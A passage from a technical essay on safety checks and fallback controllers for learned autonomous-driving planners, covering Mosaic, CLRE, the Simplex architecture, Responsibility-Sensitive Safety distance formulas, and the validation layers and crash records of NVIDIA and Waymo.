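In the example, the van is 2.5 s away, so the verifier initially accepts the bad trajectory. The scorer evaluates a longer horizon and ranks PDM-Closed's proposal with a 1 m offset higher.

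Each planner's own collision check works only at low speed and brakes at 4.05 m/s². Le Large and colleagues switched these checks off and tested the parts of Mosaic separately on the 1,118 Val14 scenarios with reactive traffic:

| | Collisions caused | Scenarios with a score of zero | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed with its own check | 25 | 35 | 92.2 |
| FlowDrive hybrid with its own check | 25 | 32 | 93.0 |
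| PDM-Closed with Mosaic's check | 17 | 28 | 92.4 |
| FlowDrive hybrid with Mosaic's check | 15 | 23 | 93.4 |
| Both planners, no check | 40 | 38 | 92.8 |
| Mosaic | 16 | 17 | 94.2 |

The stricter check and harder braking account for the reduction in collisions, since each planner alone does just as well with them. Having two planners helps in other ways, mainly by reducing the number of scenarios that score zero. On interPlan's ten accident sites, each planner scores 0 alone and Mosaic scores 30, presumably because each planner can handle part of the manoeuvre.

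The 2-second check prevents a collision only if the car can brake hard. If a car is driving at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, the check first rejects the planned trajectory 40 m from the obstacle. Stopping takes 25 m at 8 m/s², but 49 m at 4.05 m/s². On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.5, even full braking takes about 41 m. This problem cannot show up in the benchmark because the simulated tyres never slip.

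### Refining a learned trajectory

A system can have several trajectories to choose from without a second learned planner. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents CLRE, a method that adds an optimiser, a collision check and extra speed control to the end-to-end model VAD without retraining it.

The optimiser starts from several guesses, such as following VAD's plan, braking or swerving, and improves each one. Its cost function rewards progress and penalises leaving VAD's path, approaching other road users and driving close to the road edge. The check then discards any candidate that would bring the car's outline within 5 cm of another road user's forecast outline. The car follows the remaining candidate with the lowest cost.

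On Bench2Drive's 220 routes, the driving score rose from 42.3 to 55.9, a gain with a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 17 points. The success rate rose from 21% to 29%. Collisions fell from 117 to 97 even though the car drove further, and collisions per kilometre fell from 8.2 to 5.6.

Much of the gain came from getting a stalled car moving. On one route, VAD planned no movement and never left its starting position, while the refined version completed the route. When Hu and colleagues removed the reward for progress, the driving score on 36 test routes fell from 63.6 to 53.1, but collisions also fell, from 10 to 2, since a stationary car rarely reaches a hazard. When they instead removed the collision check, collisions rose from 10 to 17 with almost no change in the distance driven, which is better evidence that the check prevents crashes.

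The check relies on VAD's own detections and forecasts, so it cannot catch a road user that VAD misses. To reduce this risk, Hu and colleagues added a forward radar that limits the car's speed v according to the distance D to the nearest approaching object:

0.4·v + v²/(2·4) ≤ D − 2

The new speed control limits the car's speed so that it can stop 2 m short of the object, assuming a 0.4 s delay and braking at 4 m/s². At a distance of 20 m, the limit is 10.5 m/s. On the 36 routes, removing the speed control and its radar raised collisions from 10 to 16. The radar also makes the comparison with plain VAD less direct, since VAD has none.

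CLRE's fallback is weak. If every candidate fails the check, the car follows the centre of its route at its current speed until one passes. In the example, this would take the car straight towards the van, and only the radar could make it brake. The method is also currently too slow for a real car, because it adds 100 milliseconds to VAD's 132. The benchmark requires a command every 50 milliseconds, but it pauses the simulation until one arrives.

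### Handing over control

The computer scientist Lui Sha developed the Simplex architecture so that engineers could use a complex controller they cannot fully verify. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that normally runs the system, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one is in control.

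*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the safety argument does not require the safe controller to be as capable as the learned one. A controller that can only stop the car may be enough, if stopping is safe and the monitor acts in time.

The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while the system is still in a state from which that controller can prevent an accident. These states form the recoverable set. Nesti and colleagues calculated this set for a motor-driven pendulum, which has simple equations of motion. For a small wheeled robot, they used simple limits on speed and distance to obstacles because they considered it difficult to write equations that cover every unsafe situation. The fallback prevented failures in both systems, but neither test resembles traffic.

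The safe controller and the monitor also ran in a protected part of the computer, separate from the neural network. If the network crashes, responds too late or is hit by a cyberattack, the safe controller can still take over.

### When does a monitor have to act?

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) sets an explicit limit on how closely one car may follow another. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They argue that no car can guarantee it will avoid every accident, since a car boxed in by traffic cannot stop others from hitting it. RSS therefore aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident.

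The minimum safe distance is

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_r) − v_f²/(2·b_f)

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. RSS assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at a during the response time and then brakes at only b_r, while the front car brakes at b_f. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the same formula but wrongly describes a as the front car's acceleration.

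Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_r = 4 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s². The rear car travels 10.25 m during the response time and reaches 21 m/s. It needs another 55.1 m to stop, while the front car stops in 25 m. The safe distance is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m, or about 2 s of driving at 20 m/s.

According to *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which models Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) formally, the car must begin its evasive response whenever the gap to the car in front is shorter than the RSS safe distance. If the monitor doesn't trigger that response until the gap is 30 m, and the front car then brakes fully, the worst case is a collision at about 9 m/s.

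For the parked van in the example, v_f is zero and the safe distance at 10 m/s is 20.4 m. The learned planner can therefore stay in control for less than half a second before the monitor has to brake.

The result depends heavily on the assumed values. The table gives the safe distance when both cars drive at 20 m/s:

| Braking of the rear car | Response in 0.5 s | Response in 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 40.4 m | 56.5 m |
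| 6 m/s² | 22.0 m | 36.3 m |
| 8 m/s² | 12.8 m | 26.3 m |

With the values in the first row, the car has to brake whenever another car cuts in 30 m ahead at the same speed, which happens often in dense traffic. It usually doesn't have to brake with the values in the last row, but the guarantee fails on a wet road where the car cannot brake at 8 m/s². Mosaic's verifier is far more permissive because it assumes that the front car will hold its speed. It accepts a gap of 10 m between two cars that are both driving at 20 m/s.

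A monitor can prevent only the failures it checks for. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty instructions, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a closed area. With a Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety, the car completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no monitor. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still complete its mission raised this to 73%.

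### Can both systems fail together?

Mosaic's results suggest that its two planners fail together more often than chance would predict. The verifier rejected PDM-Closed's proposal in 0.45% of time steps and the FlowDrive hybrid's in 0.37%. If these failures were independent, it would reject both in about 0.0017% of steps. It rejected both in 0.12%, about 70 times as often. Some overlap is unavoidable because some scenes are difficult for any planner. Still, PDM-Closed had an acceptable trajectory in about two thirds of the steps where the FlowDrive hybrid did not.

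Those figures include only dangers the verifier recognised. Both planners and the verifier receive the same list of objects, so none of the three would detect a pedestrian missing from that list. In the experiment with textbook planners inside UniAD, many crashes likewise happened with both planners.

Designers usually respond by giving the backup different sensors, such as CLRE's radar, or at least a different detection method. Perception Simplex, a version of Simplex for obstacle detection, uses a conventional lidar algorithm instead of a neural network. At a distance x, the algorithm is certain to detect any obstacle at least k·x + b high, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Engineers can use this rule to calculate the highest speed at which the car can still stop in time. The guarantee covers mistakes by the neural network but not a broken or blinded lidar.

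Some experiments avoid the problem by giving the fallback privileged perception. In *Causal Scene Narration* (2026), the fallback is CARLA's rule-based driver, which is given the exact positions of all other vehicles, so the experiment can test little more than whether the switching works.

### Needless braking

A backup can intervene too often. With PlanRL, the braking rule more than halved vehicle collisions but made the car get stuck about six times as often. Nesti and colleagues warn that switching back and forth between the planner and the backup can also make the car's motion unstable. A common remedy is hysteresis, which sets a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it. For example, a monitor that takes over when the gap shrinks to 40 m might return control only when the gap reaches 50 m.

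Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, tried to reduce needless braking by letting the two systems exchange information. Sha is one of the researchers. Their design changes Perception Simplex in two ways:

- When the safety system rejects a plan, it tells the learned planner where the obstacle is and asks for a new plan. It brakes only if the new plan is also unsafe.
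- The safety system uses the learned system's lane detection to judge each obstacle. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for those in the next lane and ignores the rest.

In the van example, the planner would get a second chance to choose the 1 m offset before the safety system stopped the car.

Bansal and colleagues tested the use of lane information in CARLA with the learned planner TF++. To imitate a missed detection, they replayed its commands from a drive without obstacles. Each system drove ten times in each situation:

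| | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle in the car's lane: completed | Obstacle near the lane: completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF++ alone | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The lane information prevented most of the needless stops and caused no collisions, although the completed drives took 15 s, compared with 10.5 s for TF++. The researchers tested replanning separately on nuPlan, where the car got past an obstacle in its own lane in 29 of 39 runs. They have not yet tested the two changes together.

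Safety systems normally do not use unverified learned outputs, because a fault in those outputs could disable the backup too. Bansal and colleagues prove that a safety system that uses such outputs keeps its original guarantee if they come from a function independent of the one it backs up. They also prove that the guarantee can fail if the outputs come from an earlier processing step that both systems depend on.

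TF++ probably does not meet this condition. Its lane and obstacle outputs come from one neural network, so a fault in a shared part of the network could corrupt both. The safety system might then place a real obstacle in the wrong lane and fail to brake for it. The tests do not cover this case because the researchers assume that lane detection is correct. They also assume that obstacles are stationary and sensors never fail.

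### When stopping is dangerous

A stopped car may block a railway crossing or stand in a fast lane, and sudden braking endangers the traffic behind. Suppose a car driving at 20 m/s makes an emergency stop at 8 m/s², and another car is following 20 m behind at the same speed. If the following driver reacts after 1 s and brakes at 6 m/s², the second car hits the first at about 10 m/s. If the first car brakes at 4 m/s² instead, there is no collision.

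Under RSS, the following driver would be responsible for such a crash, but that does not protect the people in either car. Mosaic's results also leave out this risk of harder braking, because they count only collisions that the test car causes. The verifier triggered the emergency stop for about 20 s in total over 4.6 hours of simulated driving. That would be a lot on a real road, although the benchmark contains more difficult situations than ordinary driving.

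One remedy is to give the fallback more options than stopping, such as following the lane slowly or pulling over. Each added option needs more perception and planning, which makes the fallback harder to verify. Another remedy is to act earlier and more gently, as Synergistic Simplex does by releasing the throttle. Two planners can also help, because the car then needs to stop only when both proposals fail.

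### What NVIDIA and Waymo use

NVIDIA's driving software pairs an end-to-end model with a classical system. NVIDIA says the end-to-end model does the core driving and the classical system adds "safety guardrails". According to Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, the classical system runs in parallel to provide redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. The software runs in the Mercedes-Benz CLA as a level 2 system, so a human driver must supervise it at all times.

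This is clear evidence that a large supplier considers a classical backup worth its cost. The company's descriptions omit how the software chooses between the two systems and how often the classical one intervenes, so it is less clear how well the backup works. Euro NCAP's safety ratings, in which the CLA was the best performer of 2025, do not isolate the backup's effect, because they also cover crash protection and did not compare the car with and without the classical system.

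Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes a learned model that generates trajectories for its driverless cars and a separate onboard validation layer that verifies them. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) calls this layer "AI-based" and says that it uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. The layer checks each trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, so it may contain hand-written rules. Its use shows that Waymo considers an independent check necessary, but it is not evidence that a classical backup works.

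### What Waymo's crash record shows

In September 2026, Waymo reported that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than it would expect from human drivers, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That is a reduction of 841 crashes, which implies about 185 instead of about 1,025.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crashed much less often than human drivers. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). The comparison is difficult because crash data for automated cars is much harder to sort through than data for human drivers, according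 to Hughes (*IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, 2026).

These figures are strong evidence about the service as a whole, but they don't measure how much each component contributes. The low crash rate could come from the combination of cameras, lidar and radar, the detailed maps, the learned planner, the validation layer or the choice of roads. To measure the validation layer's contribution, Waymo could publish how often the layer rejects a trajectory and simulate what would have happened if the car had followed it. The layer evidently does not stop every bad plan, since the construction-zone incidents of 2026 happened months after Waymo first described it.

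The record also provides less evidence about very rare events. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimated that it would take about 30 billion miles to show a fatality rate a thousand times lower than that of human drivers. They added that the count would have to restart after every change to the planning software. Waymo's total is less than 1% of that distance and covers many software versions. This is a good argument for a readable safety rule, though they chose the thousandfold target themselves, and showing that a service is safer than human drivers takes far fewer miles.

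### The case for a single network

Tesla, Wayve and Waabi favour end-to-end networks that output driving commands directly. They say these networks are capable of humanlike reasoning, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Supporters hope that more data and better models will replace years of engineering and let newer companies expand faster. A single network can also pass on details that a hand-designed list of objects would omit.

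Waymo accepts part of this argument. It has replaced many specialised models with a few large ones, partly because it considers human assumptions about what matters in a scene "brittle". But it objects that engineers cannot easily see how a pure end-to-end system makes decisions. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that the company had tried such systems and that they did not meet its safety standard at its scale.

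Waymo has not published the results of those trials. Axios notes that the industry standards Waymo wants would favour it because of its long head start. Waymo also calls the step from driver assistance to full self-driving a "false summit". Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reads this as a criticism of Tesla, though Waymo does not name the company.

The two sides disagree more about what the car should be able to check than about training. Waymo also trains its model as a whole, but the model produces objects and road layouts that other software can use to validate a trajectory. A company with a single network could still add a monitor, as NVIDIA does. The monitor would need its own perception, because a network that outputs only driving commands doesn't provide a list of objects to check those commands against.
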